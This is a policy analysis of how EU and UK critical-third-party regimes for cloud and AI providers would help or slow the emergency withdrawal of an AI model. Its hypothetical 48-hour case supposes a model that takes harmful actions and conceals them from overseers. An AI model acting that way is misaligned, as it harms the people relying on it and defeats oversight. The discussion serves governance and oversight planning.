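# Designating AI and Cloud Providers as Critical Infrastructure, and Whether It Helps or Hinders Emergency Withdrawal

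## What designation means and what an emergency withdrawal of AI would involve

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems that a country cannot lose for long without serious harm to its security, economy or people's health. The usual examples are electricity grids, water supply, hospitals, payment networks and telephone lines. Many governments keep legal lists of such systems, or of the companies that provide them. Designation means formally adding a provider, an asset or a sector to the list. A designated provider takes on duties, such as reporting incidents and managing risks in its supply chain, and the authorities gain powers over it.

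Regulators have recently begun to oversee some cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing, storage and software, directly because so much of banking and government now depends on them. The European Union has designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to finance, and the UK Treasury designated its first four on 10 July 2026, according to *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The four are arms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Customers also commonly use their clouds to access AI models that other companies develop, but none of the four is mainly a model developer like OpenAI or Anthropic.

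An emergency withdrawal means stopping the use of an AI model or service within hours or days because continuing looks too dangerous. Critical infrastructure law grew largely out of worry about services stopping, while an emergency withdrawal deliberately stops one. Whether designating a provider would speed up or slow down a withdrawal is an open question, and the same facts can support either answer.

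### Where a withdrawal can be aimed

An AI system usually reaches its users through several companies. When a hospital clerk asks an AI application to summarise a referral letter, the application passes the letter to a model developed by a model provider. The model runs on a cloud provider's machines, in a data centre that may belong to yet another firm. Somebody could cut off the service at any of these points.

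| Layer | How a withdrawal there would work | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | The operator cuts power or network links to the machines | Everything else on those machines, AI or not |
| Cloud | The cloud provider takes the model out of its catalogue, or closes accounts | One model for all that cloud's customers, or all of a customer's computing |
| Model | The model provider stops serving a version, or sends requests to a different one | Every application built on that version |
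| Application | The vendor or the customer switches off the AI feature or swaps the model | One function, such as fraud screening |
| User | An employer revokes staff accounts and the credentials of software agents | One organisation's use |

Low in the chain, a few people can stop a great deal, including much that nobody wanted stopped. Acting higher up does little damage but requires thousands of separate organisations to act, and some will be late or will not know that a product they bought contains the model. The model layer seems the natural target, although a developer may need a cloud provider's help if the model runs on the provider's machines, and no single company can recall the copies of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download.

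The scope of an order matters as much as the layer. Withdrawing one version of a model is the least disruptive, because customers can go back to the previous version, and most of their software will keep working if the two behave alike. Withdrawing a provider's service from one sector, such as banking, leaves the same model in use in others, such as hospitals. Withdrawing a whole provider is far more disruptive, and for a large cloud provider it would take down payroll systems, websites and databases that have nothing to do with AI.

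Four kinds of actor could withdraw an AI system in an emergency. The provider controls the model directly and has the best view of who is using it, but it also has revenue and reputation to lose. A customer can stop only its own use. A sector supervisor, such as a financial regulator, can act on the firms it oversees and sometimes on their suppliers, but it has no authority over other sectors. The state can in principle act across all sectors, through whatever emergency, security or product-safety laws it has, though those laws vary considerably in how well they fit software.

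### Why speed matters

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups. An agent here is a model that acts through other software as well as answering questions.

There are two reasons to stop a misaligned AI system first and investigate afterwards. Ordinary software faults tend to be noticeable, but a misaligned system may hide what it does, in which case its operators cannot tell how much harm has already happened or how much another day would add. The same model also serves many organisations at once, so a flaw found in one place probably exists in all of them.

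The damage a misaligned agent could do in a day depends on what it is allowed to do, and UK financial firms so far differ in what they allow. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published a joint survey on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, 46% had agents that could execute actions within predefined rules, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% had, or planned within a year, agents that trade, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

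For now, a bank's AI agents are unlikely to empty its accounts overnight. But coding agents were among the most widely deployed types, and the code they write remains after the model is withdrawn. Withdrawal prevents new actions but doesn't undo earlier ones, which is an argument for acting early rather than waiting for complete information.

### How deep the dependence runs

The same survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), is the best recent measure of the harm a withdrawal would do. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported, but 53% of those rated highly material, whose failure would do the most harm. The share of highly material systems from outside suppliers was 35% in 2024.

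The 53% figure comes from a survey of 196 firms, and the regulators caution that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between years. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, adds that only about 7% of reported systems counted as highly material, down from 16% in 2024, although their absolute number rose. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems. The 53% therefore describes a small set of important systems and does not show that half of British finance runs on third-party AI.

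Firms' knowledge of these systems may matter more for a withdrawal than the number of systems they have. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems built in-house. For third-party AI, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms, and around half reported ongoing monitoring. A model that concealed its actions would have a fair chance of going undetected by these customers. They would more likely learn of the problem from the vendor, an outside researcher or the authorities.

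Concentration differs by layer. In 2026 the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. In the regulators' 2024 survey, summarised in CMS's *BoE/FCA*, the top three providers' share was 73% for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. If that pattern still holds, substitutability (how easily and quickly customers could replace what they lose) is better for models than for the clouds they run on. Withdrawing a model should therefore disrupt customers less than withdrawing a cloud, provided that they have prepared to switch. Firms do not expect to become less exposed. While 40% rated critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern for the present, 63% did so for the next one to three years.

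### What a sudden loss does: October 2025

The closest thing to a live test of losing a provider was an accidental outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its DynamoDB database service became unreachable in northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault arose in the automated programs that update the service's entries in DNS, the directory that turns internet names into numeric addresses. One program had fallen behind and overwrote a newer DNS plan with an old one. Another then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which removed the service's addresses from the directory, and the automation could not restore them.

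Engineers restored the entries in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption continued for about twelve more. The system that manages AWS's physical servers depended on DynamoDB, and when the database returned, that system had so many servers to re-register that registrations expired before it could finish. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this, so engineers tried several remedies before they cut the incoming work and restarted machines selectively. A backlog in network settings followed, and then failures in the systems that spread traffic between servers. For almost three hours at the start, customers could not open a support case.

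In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland could not use online banking, the tax authority's website went down, and National Rail and the London Stock Exchange Group's data feed had failures, according to MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem*. A government inquiry found that the Amazon outage had affected several suppliers and departments, PublicTechnology reported, and a week later a Microsoft outage reportedly affected Heathrow Airport and the bank NatWest. Counts of user complaints about the Amazon outage, which measure annoyance better than harm, range from 6.5 million (MPA) to more than 11 million (Salina Post, 2025) and more than 17 million (a year-end tally cited in TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025*, 2025). DW called the Amazon outage the largest internet disruption since the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, which disabled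 systems in hospitals, banks and airports.

The outage is an imperfect guide to withdrawing AI. Everyone involved wanted the service back, and it came back. After a withdrawal, customers need a replacement model, and they may need it for months. But authorities can give some warning and choose the order of withdrawal, removing marketing tools first and clinical ones last. The outage gives a reasonable picture of losing a large part of a cloud without notice, but it greatly overstates the disruption from losing a single model version.

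Virtual machines that were already running when the fault began kept running, but AWS could not start new ones. On servers whose registration had lapsed, it also could not process changes of state, including shutdowns. The controls that stop a service can therefore fail along with the controls that start it. Customers who already had copies of their database tables in other regions could keep using them, though the copies fell out of sync with Virginia.

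### The case that designation helps, and the case that it hinders

The outage also pushed British politicians towards designation. Computer Weekly (2025) reported that Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to a Treasury minister, apparently during the outage, to ask why the Treasury had not designated AWS when it had held the power to do so since January. Three months later, the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year.

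People who think designation would ease a withdrawal can point to information, regulatory powers and practice at handling incidents. A supervisor that does not know which banks use which supplier cannot judge what a withdrawal order would disrupt. From March 2027 UK financial firms must submit yearly registers of their material third-party arrangements, which will also help regulators identify candidates for designation. If a provider designated by the Treasury breaks the rules, regulators can put conditions on its services or bar it from supplying authorised firms, as Morrison Foerster explain. Designated providers must also have arrangements for managing and reporting incidents, so the people who would have to carry out a withdrawal at least know each other, and may have rehearsed something like it. Without a rehearsed plan, AWS's engineers had to improvise before dawn. A bank that can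 survive a supplier's failure could probably also cope with an order to stop using it.

There is also a case that designation hinders withdrawal. When deciding whether to designate a provider, UK regulators consider how much firms rely on it, how important the services it supports are, what disruption would do and whether substitutes exist. Designation is therefore close to an official finding that customers could not easily manage without the provider. An official who later wanted it switched off would have to argue against that finding, and the provider's lawyers could cite it. The duties that come with designation also favour continued operation because, as Wraight notes, oversight under the UK regime is limited to resilience, which in practice means keeping the service running. Customers may also treat designation as a seal of approval and stop paying for alternatives, which would make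 them as dependent on the provider as the designation assumed.

These arguments differ on whether designation creates dependence or merely recognises dependence that already exists. The timing favours the second view, since third-party systems rose from 17% of reported AI systems in 2022 to 33% in 2024, before the UK had designated any provider. The claim that designation hinders withdrawal therefore has to rest on how the status affects the later choices of officials and customers. The claim that it helps is also incomplete, because powers over a cloud provider's service to banks do not amount to a power to stop one model everywhere, and a regulator may hold a power for years without daring to use it.

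### The 48-hour case

Suppose an undesignated provider offers an AI model through two clouds that are designated as critical to finance. Banks use the model to screen payments and write code, hospitals use it to summarise patient records, and ministries use it to draft replies and sort casework. Outside evaluators discover that the model has been taking harmful actions and hiding them from the people who oversee it. The authorities want it withdrawn within 48 hours, a little more than three times the length of the AWS outage. This case is hypothetical, but real withdrawals have happened, including the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from the US developer Anthropic.

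"Off" here means that no bank, hospital or ministry can get an answer from the model by any route, and that the passwords and access keys its agents held no longer work. The concealment makes a narrow order hard to justify, because logs may be incomplete and the previous version, the obvious replacement, may have the same fault. A financial supervisor could put pressure on the banks and perhaps the two cloud providers, but it has no authority over hospitals.

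The two clouds also have to remove the model together. To protect against outages, a bank may have set up its software to switch to the second cloud whenever the first one fails. If only the first cloud removes the model, the bank's software will treat the removal as a failure, reroute its requests within seconds, and keep using the same model on the second cloud.

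## How the EU and the UK designate and oversee critical technology providers

In the 48-hour case, financial supervisors oversee the two clouds but not the company that made the dangerous model. Real law would probably produce the same split. The EU and the UK both designate suppliers whose sudden absence would hurt banks, insurers and markets, so they were always likely to designate the big clouds before the model developers that sell through them.

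### How the EU identifies a critical provider

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), governs technology risk in a financial sector of about 22,000 firms. Three EU agencies, together called the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), designate critical technology providers. One agency covers banking, another covers insurance and pensions, and the third, ESMA, covers securities markets.

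The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) start with financial firms' contracts when deciding which technology providers to designate as critical. Every financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT), and national supervisors report on these contracts to the ESAs once a year. The ESAs can then see which suppliers repeatedly support functions that firms class as critical or important, such as taking payments.

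Article 31 sets four criteria, and a designation must rest on all of them. The ESAs consider how much damage a large-scale operational failure of the provider would do to financial services, and how important the firms that rely on it are. They also consider how far those firms' critical functions depend on it, whether directly or through subcontractors, and how hard it would be to replace. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turned these criteria into a two-stage assessment. The first stage is arithmetic, and a provider has to pass every part of it:

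- At least 10% of the firms in one category (banks, say, or insurers) use the provider for critical or important functions, and those customers hold at least 10% of the category's assets.
- Its customers include one bank of global systemic importance, or three banks of systemic importance within Europe, or one of the latter with an importance score above 3,000. They must also include systemic institutions of another kind. One exchange, clearing house, securities depository or trade repository is enough, or three of any other type.
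- For at least 10% of the firms in one category, either no other provider has the capacity to take over or moving to another would be highly difficult.

The scores of all the banks in a country add up to 10,000, so a bank with a score of 3,000 makes up about 30% of the national banking system. The 10% thresholds are easier to meet than they look, because a provider has to meet them in only one category and some categories are very small. A provider would need 200 customers in a category of 2,000 banks, but only two in a category of 15 clearing houses, if those two held a tenth of the assets.

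In the second stage, officials use their judgement to assess how badly customers would suffer if the provider discontinued its services, whether those customers depend on one another, how critical the service is to them, and whether real alternatives exist. They also consider the provider's own dependence on subcontractors. The assessment of discontinuation is close to what an official would want before ordering a withdrawal, and officials have already made it without the pressure of an emergency. But it covers the provider's services generally. The delegated regulation does not require a separate estimate for one AI model in a cloud's catalogue, which an official would need in the 48-hour case.

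The data may also be out of date. The ESAs may work from registers they received by the end of the previous year, so a list published in November can describe dependence as it stood at least ten months earlier. This delay matters little for data centres but more for AI models, which banks can adopt in far less time.

### From notice to oversight

A provider that meets the criteria receives a notice and has six weeks to object in a reasoned statement. The agency handling the case can then ask for further information, due within 30 days. Once the ESAs have decided, oversight must begin within a month, and the provider must tell its financial customers about its new status. If every step runs to its limit, about three and a half months pass between the notice and the first day of oversight, not counting the time officials take to decide. The EU could not designate a model provider in response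 to a 48-hour emergency, so the status helps only if it is already in place.

The scheme excludes some suppliers, including financial firms that sell technology to one another, in-house suppliers within a group, and providers that work in a single member state for purely domestic firms. A provider that qualifies but is not on the list can apply to join it, and the ESAs must decide within six months. Under the European Commission's (2025) rules for these applications, the applicant must show that it is critical under the ordinary criteria, and the ESAs should reject an incomplete file. A model provider could therefore volunteer for designation, but it would still have to meet the thresholds.

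EU financial firms may use a designated non-EU provider only if it sets up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of designation. The subsidiary gives European officials someone in the EU to deal with, but it may not employ the engineers who could remove a model. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the host country's authorities do not object. If it cannot inspect them, it has to work from the facts and documents it already has.

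### What the EU's overseers can enforce

Each designated provider has a Lead Overseer, which is the ESA responsible for the sector that accounts for the largest share of the provider's customers' total assets. The Lead Overseer can investigate and inspect the provider and demand information, including contracts, incident reports and details of subcontractors. It can also issue recommendations on matters such as security updates, contract terms and the use of subcontractors in other countries, and require the provider to report what it did in response.

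Penalties back some of these powers. If a provider has not complied with a demand for information, an inspection or a follow-up report at least 30 days after receiving it, the Lead Overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A company with annual turnover of €73 billion, or €200 million a day, would owe up to €2 million a day and about €365 million in total, which is 0.5% of its annual turnover and a substantial sum, but one a large cloud provider could afford.

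A provider can be fined for refusing to report on how it has followed a recommendation, but not for declining to follow it. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *DORA* (2025), a provider that declines must explain why, and the authorities can publicise its refusal. As a last resort, the authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service.

The procedure is also slow. Before using its powers, the Lead Overseer has to consult the Oversight Forum, a committee with a senior supervisor from every member state. Before issuing a recommendation, it must give the provider 30 days to submit evidence of the expected effects on customers outside finance, and it must try to minimise disruption to them. A hospital's dependence on a cloud provider is not a ground for designating the provider under DORA, but once the provider is designated, that dependence becomes a reason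 for the overseer to hold back.

Designation also limits what national supervisors may do alone. Once the Lead Overseer has adopted and sent out its yearly plan for a provider, a national authority may take measures concerning that provider only with the Lead Overseer's agreement. The rule sensibly prevents 27 countries from giving one cloud provider conflicting instructions. But a national supervisor that learned of a dangerous model outside office hours would need an extra approval before taking measures concerning the provider, only because the provider is designated.

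In the 48-hour case, a Lead Overseer's most useful power would be to request information. It could ask both cloud providers which financial firms were using the model and through which accounts, and it could set a short deadline. DORA obliges the providers to cooperate in good faith, but they may lawfully ignore a simple request, and even a formal decision carries no penalty for the first 30 days. The answer would therefore arrive in time only if the providers were willing to help, which they probably would be.

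### The UK's test and process

British law relies on judgement where the EU uses numerical thresholds. Section 312L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which Parliament added in 2023, allows the Treasury to designate a supplier if it considers that a failure in the supplier's services or a disruption to them "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". The Treasury must consider how much the services matter to activities that are essential to the economy or to financial stability, and how many financial firms, of what types, use them. The section sets no percentage thresholds and does not mention substitutability, which can decide a case in the EU, although the UK regulators take it into account before they recommend a supplier.

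The process usually begins with such a recommendation. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties*, officials then talk to the supplier, the regulators and other relevant organisations, and weigh the evidence before they decide. The Act requires the Treasury to consult the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the FCA. It must also give the supplier written notice and a "reasonable period" to respond. The Treasury designates a supplier by making regulations.

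The UK sets no minimum notice period, so in principle it could designate a supplier much faster than the EU, perhaps in days if the Treasury thought very short notice reasonable. The regulators' rules would then bind the supplier immediately, and the regulators could give it directions. In practice the Treasury has moved slowly. The power became law in August 2023 and the rules took effect in January 2025. But the rules apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated, as Morrison Foerster explain, and there were none until July 2026.

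In the UK, a designated supplier is called a critical third party (CTP) and must identify and manage risks to its critical services. It must also keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators can demand information, appoint investigators, commission reports from outside experts and, with a warrant, enter premises. They can also demand information from other companies in the supplier's group, so they could question an AI developer that is a sister company of a designated cloud provider if they reasonably needed the answers to oversee the cloud provider.

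That oversight covers only the systemic services the supplier provides to UK finance. The FCA also stresses that designation is not authorisation, the licence a bank needs to operate, so oversight does not mean the regulators have approved the supplier's products.

The UK regulators periodically review whether each CTP still meets the criteria and make recommendations to the Treasury, which decides whether to remove the provider from the list. The EU's yearly update of its own list serves the same purpose.

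### Who is on the lists

The ESAs published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers (CTPPs), the EU's counterpart of the British CTPs, on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies. The list is yearly, so the second is due around the end of 2026.

The UK's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the Treasury's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Treasury added five more on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These five are more specialised than the cloud providers. BlackRock, for example, provides financial institutions with Aladdin, an investment management platform.

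| Main business | EU list, November 2025 | UK list, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange | None |
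| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion | None |
| Financial data, software and payments | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |
| Developing AI models | None | None |

No company whose main business is developing AI models is on either list. Some of the listed groups build models, most prominently Google, and the EU assesses a group's services as a whole. But the authorities named companies that sell cloud services, and did so because of how much finance depends on those services.

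Besides independent model developers, the EU's list omits other suppliers that Morgan Lewis say arguably meet its criteria. They point out that a global outage on the day the list came out showed how much depends on companies further down the supply chain. They suggest that the authorities may oversee such companies indirectly, by examining how the designated providers manage their subcontractors. An AI model in a cloud provider's catalogue might be scrutinised in a similar way.

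Five companies appear on both lists, and for Amazon, Google and Microsoft both lists name the same legal entity, so the authorities had good reason to coordinate. In January 2026 British regulators signed a memorandum of understanding with the ESAs to strengthen cooperation on critical technology providers and reduce the risks from cyberattacks and web outages, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). The FCA says the memorandum is for coordination and information sharing. In the 48-hour case, it would give the British and EU authorities an established channel for warning each other about the model, which is useful because a bank's software can fail over to another cloud in seconds, but it would not give either side authority over the model's developer.

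### Parliament's request and the Treasury's answer

The absence of AI developers from the British list is partly a choice. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, and accused the regulators of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026).

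Parliament published the replies on 16 April as the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). In its reply, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury pointed out that financial firms already have to manage the risks of the technology they use, including AI. It also said it was gathering evidence to support possible designation decisions. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, told Computer Weekly that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but that the Treasury's "apparent inertia" was perplexing.

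The July designations met the part of the committee's request that concerned cloud providers. The committee welcomed them, but Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee also told the government it might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grew. The law sets no limit on the number of designations, so the Treasury could add them, but it told the committee in a letter quoted in HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* that it expected to designate "only a small number" of suppliers. The November round added an asset manager's software platform and a payments company, but no AI developer. By early December, with less than a month left before the committee's deadline, the government had still not met the part of the request that concerned AI developers.

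The Treasury's caution is easy to defend under the Act, which lets it designate a supplier only if disruption could threaten the financial system. Few British firms yet give AI agents much freedom to act. The drawback for emergency withdrawal is that, until the Treasury designates a developer, the financial regulators have no powers over it under this regime and would have to deal with it through the banks and cloud providers that use its models.

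### Whether a model provider would qualify

Suppose several of Europe's largest banks and one big clearing house use the model from the 48-hour case, all through the two clouds. The table gives the model provider's likely result under each test.

| Test | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10% of firms and of assets in one category | Possible | Hard to reach among thousands of banks, much easier among clearing houses |
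| EU: systemically important customers | Probably met | One global bank and one systemic clearing house are enough |
| EU: difficult to replace | Doubtful | Rival models exist, often in the same cloud's catalogue |
| UK: threat to stability or confidence | Possible | No numerical threshold, so the Treasury's opinion decides |

The first EU test depends on how customers describe their activities, because only services that support critical or important functions count. A bank would probably include payment screening but might leave out a coding assistant, even though the assistant's code could end up in the payment system.

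When banks get AI models through cloud providers, their contracts are with those providers rather than the models' developers. EU law covers this, since the criteria include indirect reliance and the ESAs can assess and designate subcontractors. But the ESAs can do so only if they know that a subcontractor is involved, and many financial firms know little about the AI they buy from others. If a model reaches a bank inside another vendor's product, the data might never link it to its developer.

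The application would most likely fail the replaceability test. In the British regulators' 2024 survey, model providers were considerably less concentrated than cloud providers, and a customer can sometimes change models without leaving its cloud. But a bank may have spent a year adjusting its software and controls to one model's behaviour, and would have to test any replacement before using it for payments. If a tenth of the firms in some category could show that such a move was highly difficult, the provider would pass the test. The delegated regulation does not define "highly difficult", so it is unclear how firms would show this.

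Leaving out providers that are easy to replace is partly sensible, because the authorities can withdraw such a provider's model without much damage, so it has less need of the planning that designation brings. But ease of replacement is unrelated to danger. A widely used model with five good substitutes may be just as capable of concealing harmful actions as one with none, yet under the EU's rules its developer would probably stay off the list. The UK could still designate the developer if the Treasury thought that losing payment screening at several banks at once would destabilise the financial system.

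The hospitals and ministries in the case would not count towards the threshold in the EU or the UK. If every hospital in a country used the model but no financial firm did, its developer could not qualify for designation under either regime.

### Disruption and misbehaviour

A more basic mismatch with emergency withdrawal is that these regimes were written to deal with services that stop. The EU's first criterion is based on a scenario in which a provider suffers a "large scale operational failure to provide its services". ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) gives the purpose of oversight as sound management of ICT risk, so that the services financial firms rely on are resilient. A model that answers every request promptly while working towards harmful ends has had no operational failure of this kind.

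The British wording is slightly broader. The Treasury may consider a "failure in" the provision of a service as well as a disruption to it, and a payment-screening model that secretly lets fraudulent transfers through has arguably failed to provide the service the bank bought. The discovery could also damage confidence in the financial system, which section 312L mentions separately from stability. A lawyer could argue for designation on those words. The Treasury has not had to say whether it would accept that argument, because in all nine designations so far the concern is losing the supplier's service.

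Once a cloud provider is on the EU's list, the Lead Overseer has somewhat wider scope. It assesses the quality and security of the provider's services as well as their continuity, and the provider's ability to protect the integrity of data. If a model in the provider's catalogue were altering a bank's records, the overseer could fairly treat that as an integrity problem and recommend that the provider change how it offers the model to financial firms. The provider would have up to 30 days to comment before the overseer issued the recommendation, and would face no penalty payment if it then declined to follow it.

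## Last-resort powers to suspend or end service from a designated provider

A Lead Overseer cannot order a designated provider to stop a service. If the provider declines to follow a recommendation, the supervisors of the banks and insurers that use the service can order those firms to suspend their use of it or end the contract. British regulators have a comparable power to ban a provider from the financial sector. They can also give the provider binding directions, which are much better suited to a 48-hour emergency.

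### From recommendation to order in the EU

Under Article 42 of the European Union's DORA, a recommendation to a provider can lead to an order to its customers. Before the Lead Overseer issues a recommendation, the provider has 30 days to submit evidence about customers outside finance. After it is issued, the provider has 60 calendar days to accept it or explain why it will not. National supervisors tell financial firms about the risks in the recommendation, and the firms must take those risks into account. For banks that EU law classes as significant, the supervisor is the European Central Bank. If a supervisor thinks a firm has done too little, it must notify the firm that an order may follow. Then, "as a measure of last resort", it can order the firm to suspend its use of all or part of the service until the provider has dealt with the risks, or to end the contract if necessary.

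The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Guidelines on the oversight cooperation and information exchange* (2024) add another step. Before notifying a firm, the supervisor should tell the Lead Overseer, which has 10 working days to give a non-binding assessment of how the order would affect the provider. If the supervisor flags the order as urgent, the Lead Overseer should respond "with the shortest possible delay".

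The table shows how long the process takes if the Lead Overseer asks for the provider's evidence on Tuesday 12 January 2027. In the middle column, everyone uses all the time available. In the right-hand column, officials interpret every provision in the way that allows the fastest action.

| Step | Full time | Shortest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lead Overseer asks for the provider's evidence | 12 January | 12 January |
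| Lead Overseer issues the recommendation | 11 February | 11 February |
| Provider accepts or explains | 12 April | Supervisor does not wait |
| Lead Overseer assesses the planned order, and the supervisor notifies the bank | 26 April | 12 February |
| Supervisor orders the bank to suspend the service | 25 June | 15 February |
| Bank stops using the service | After a transition period of no fixed length | After a transition period of no fixed length |

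The slow version takes 164 days and the quick one 34, not counting any investigation beforehand or transition period afterward. If the Lead Overseer investigated first, it would have up to three months after finishing to adopt its recommendations.

The initial 30 days are the hardest to shorten. The guidelines let the Lead Overseer shorten the time limits set in the guidelines when a case needs prompt action, but not those set in DORA. A provider could send its evidence within hours, but a provider that cooperative would probably remove the model from its catalogue without an order.

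The quick version also depends on the supervisor not having to wait for the provider's answer. Article 42 does not expressly require it to wait, but the list of factors it must weigh applies "upon receiving" the provider's report on what it has done about the recommendation. If that report is a precondition for an order, the 15 February date cannot be met.

### An unclear 60 days

The notice to the bank is the least clear part of the procedure. Under Article 42(4), the supervisor warns the bank of a possible "decision being taken, within 60 calendar days" of receiving the notice, if the bank lacks appropriate contractual arrangements to address the risks.

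The 60 days could be a deadline for the supervisor, which could then issue the order the day after giving notice but might have to start again if the period ran out. Or they could be a waiting period that gives the firm two months to renegotiate its contracts before any order. The phrasing favours a deadline, since the time limit directly follows "a decision being taken". The purpose of the notice favours a waiting period, because a warning is of little use to a bank that has only a day to renegotiate with a large cloud provider.

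The guidelines do not settle whether supervisors must wait out the 60 days. Their points on the notice do not mention the period, and a footnote only repeats DORA's wording. Their fast track for urgent orders makes more sense if supervisors do not have to wait two months afterwards, but a bank that appealed against a next-day order would have a reasonable case. If it won, even the quick timetable would run to mid-April.

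The supervisor's warning poses a further problem for emergency withdrawal because it concerns firms without "appropriate contractual arrangements". A bank might therefore avoid an order by obtaining better audit rights or a promise of faster incident reports. Those are sensible remedies for a supplier with poor backups, but they would not change the behaviour of a model that conceals harmful actions. The bank could also keep using the model while it negotiated the new terms.

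### Orders to customers

An Article 42 order binds the bank, and the provider can keep offering the service to everyone else. The provider's only duty is to cooperate fully with the affected firms as they suspend or end their use of it. Each supervisor decides for its own firms, so a bank in one country might have to stop using a model that a competitor in another country still uses. The Lead Overseer can point out such differences and issue a private opinion, but it cannot make the supervisors agree.

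The advantage of acting through customers is precision. A supervisor can suspend part of a service, so it could order a bank to stop using one AI model without affecting the rest of its cloud account. It could also require the bank to switch off its coding agents at once but allow more time to replace payment screening. However, the bank has to find every place where it uses the model, including inside products bought from other vendors, whereas the cloud provider could remove the model for all its customers in one operation.

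The supervisor must also consider whether the order would put the continuity of the bank's business at risk despite the bank's own efforts. Other factors include how serious the provider's non-compliance is, how long it has lasted, whether it was deliberate and whether it made financial crime easier. The supervisor may therefore decide that a model is dangerous enough to justify some disruption, but it must still give the bank the time it needs to adjust its contracts and carry out its exit plan. DORA sets no maximum for this period, and its length would depend on how well the bank had prepared.

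### A shorter route through Article 50

Article 50 gives supervisors general powers to enforce DORA against financial firms. They can order a firm to stop, temporarily or permanently, any practice they consider contrary to the regulation, and they can take any type of measure to keep firms compliant. The article contains no 30-day or 60-day periods. An order must give reasons, and the firm can appeal. In some countries the supervisor may have to apply to a court, so the speed of enforcement would vary.

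A supervisor can use these powers without a recommendation to the provider, but only if the bank has committed a breach. DORA requires financial firms to manage the risks of the technology they buy. A bank that kept using a model after its supervisor had passed on good evidence of concealed harmful actions would arguably breach that requirement, and a determined supervisor could reach that conclusion in a day. A bank that stopped using the model at once would not have committed this breach, but it would not need an order to stop.

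This route is available whether or not the provider is designated. But if the bank got the model through a designated cloud, its lawyers would have an extra objection. Article 42 orders are themselves decisions "in accordance with Article 50", so the lawyers could argue that legislators wrote a special procedure for designated providers and that supervisors may not skip it. The supervisor could answer that Article 42 deals with risks the provider has left unaddressed, while Article 50 deals with the bank's own breach. The supervisor's reading seems better, since Article 50 gives supervisors all the powers they need to fulfil their duties. Still, designation does not speed up an order to a bank and may slow it down.

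### The British ban

Section 312R (*Disciplinary measures*) of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* allows the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority or the FCA to publish a notice restricting a CTP's dealings with financial firms. The notice can forbid the provider to serve the firms, forbid the firms to use the provider, or attach conditions to either. It can therefore bind both sides of the contract, which an order under DORA cannot.

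The regulator can publish such a notice only if it considers that the provider has broken a requirement of the regime. A dangerous model in a cloud provider's catalogue does not by itself show a breach, because the provider may also have been unaware of the danger until outside evaluators discovered it. In its statement of policy on enforcement, the Bank of England (2024) says it will consider how far the provider was responsible for a breach, including any agreed split of responsibility. A cloud provider could argue that another company built the model and that the customer bank chose to use it.

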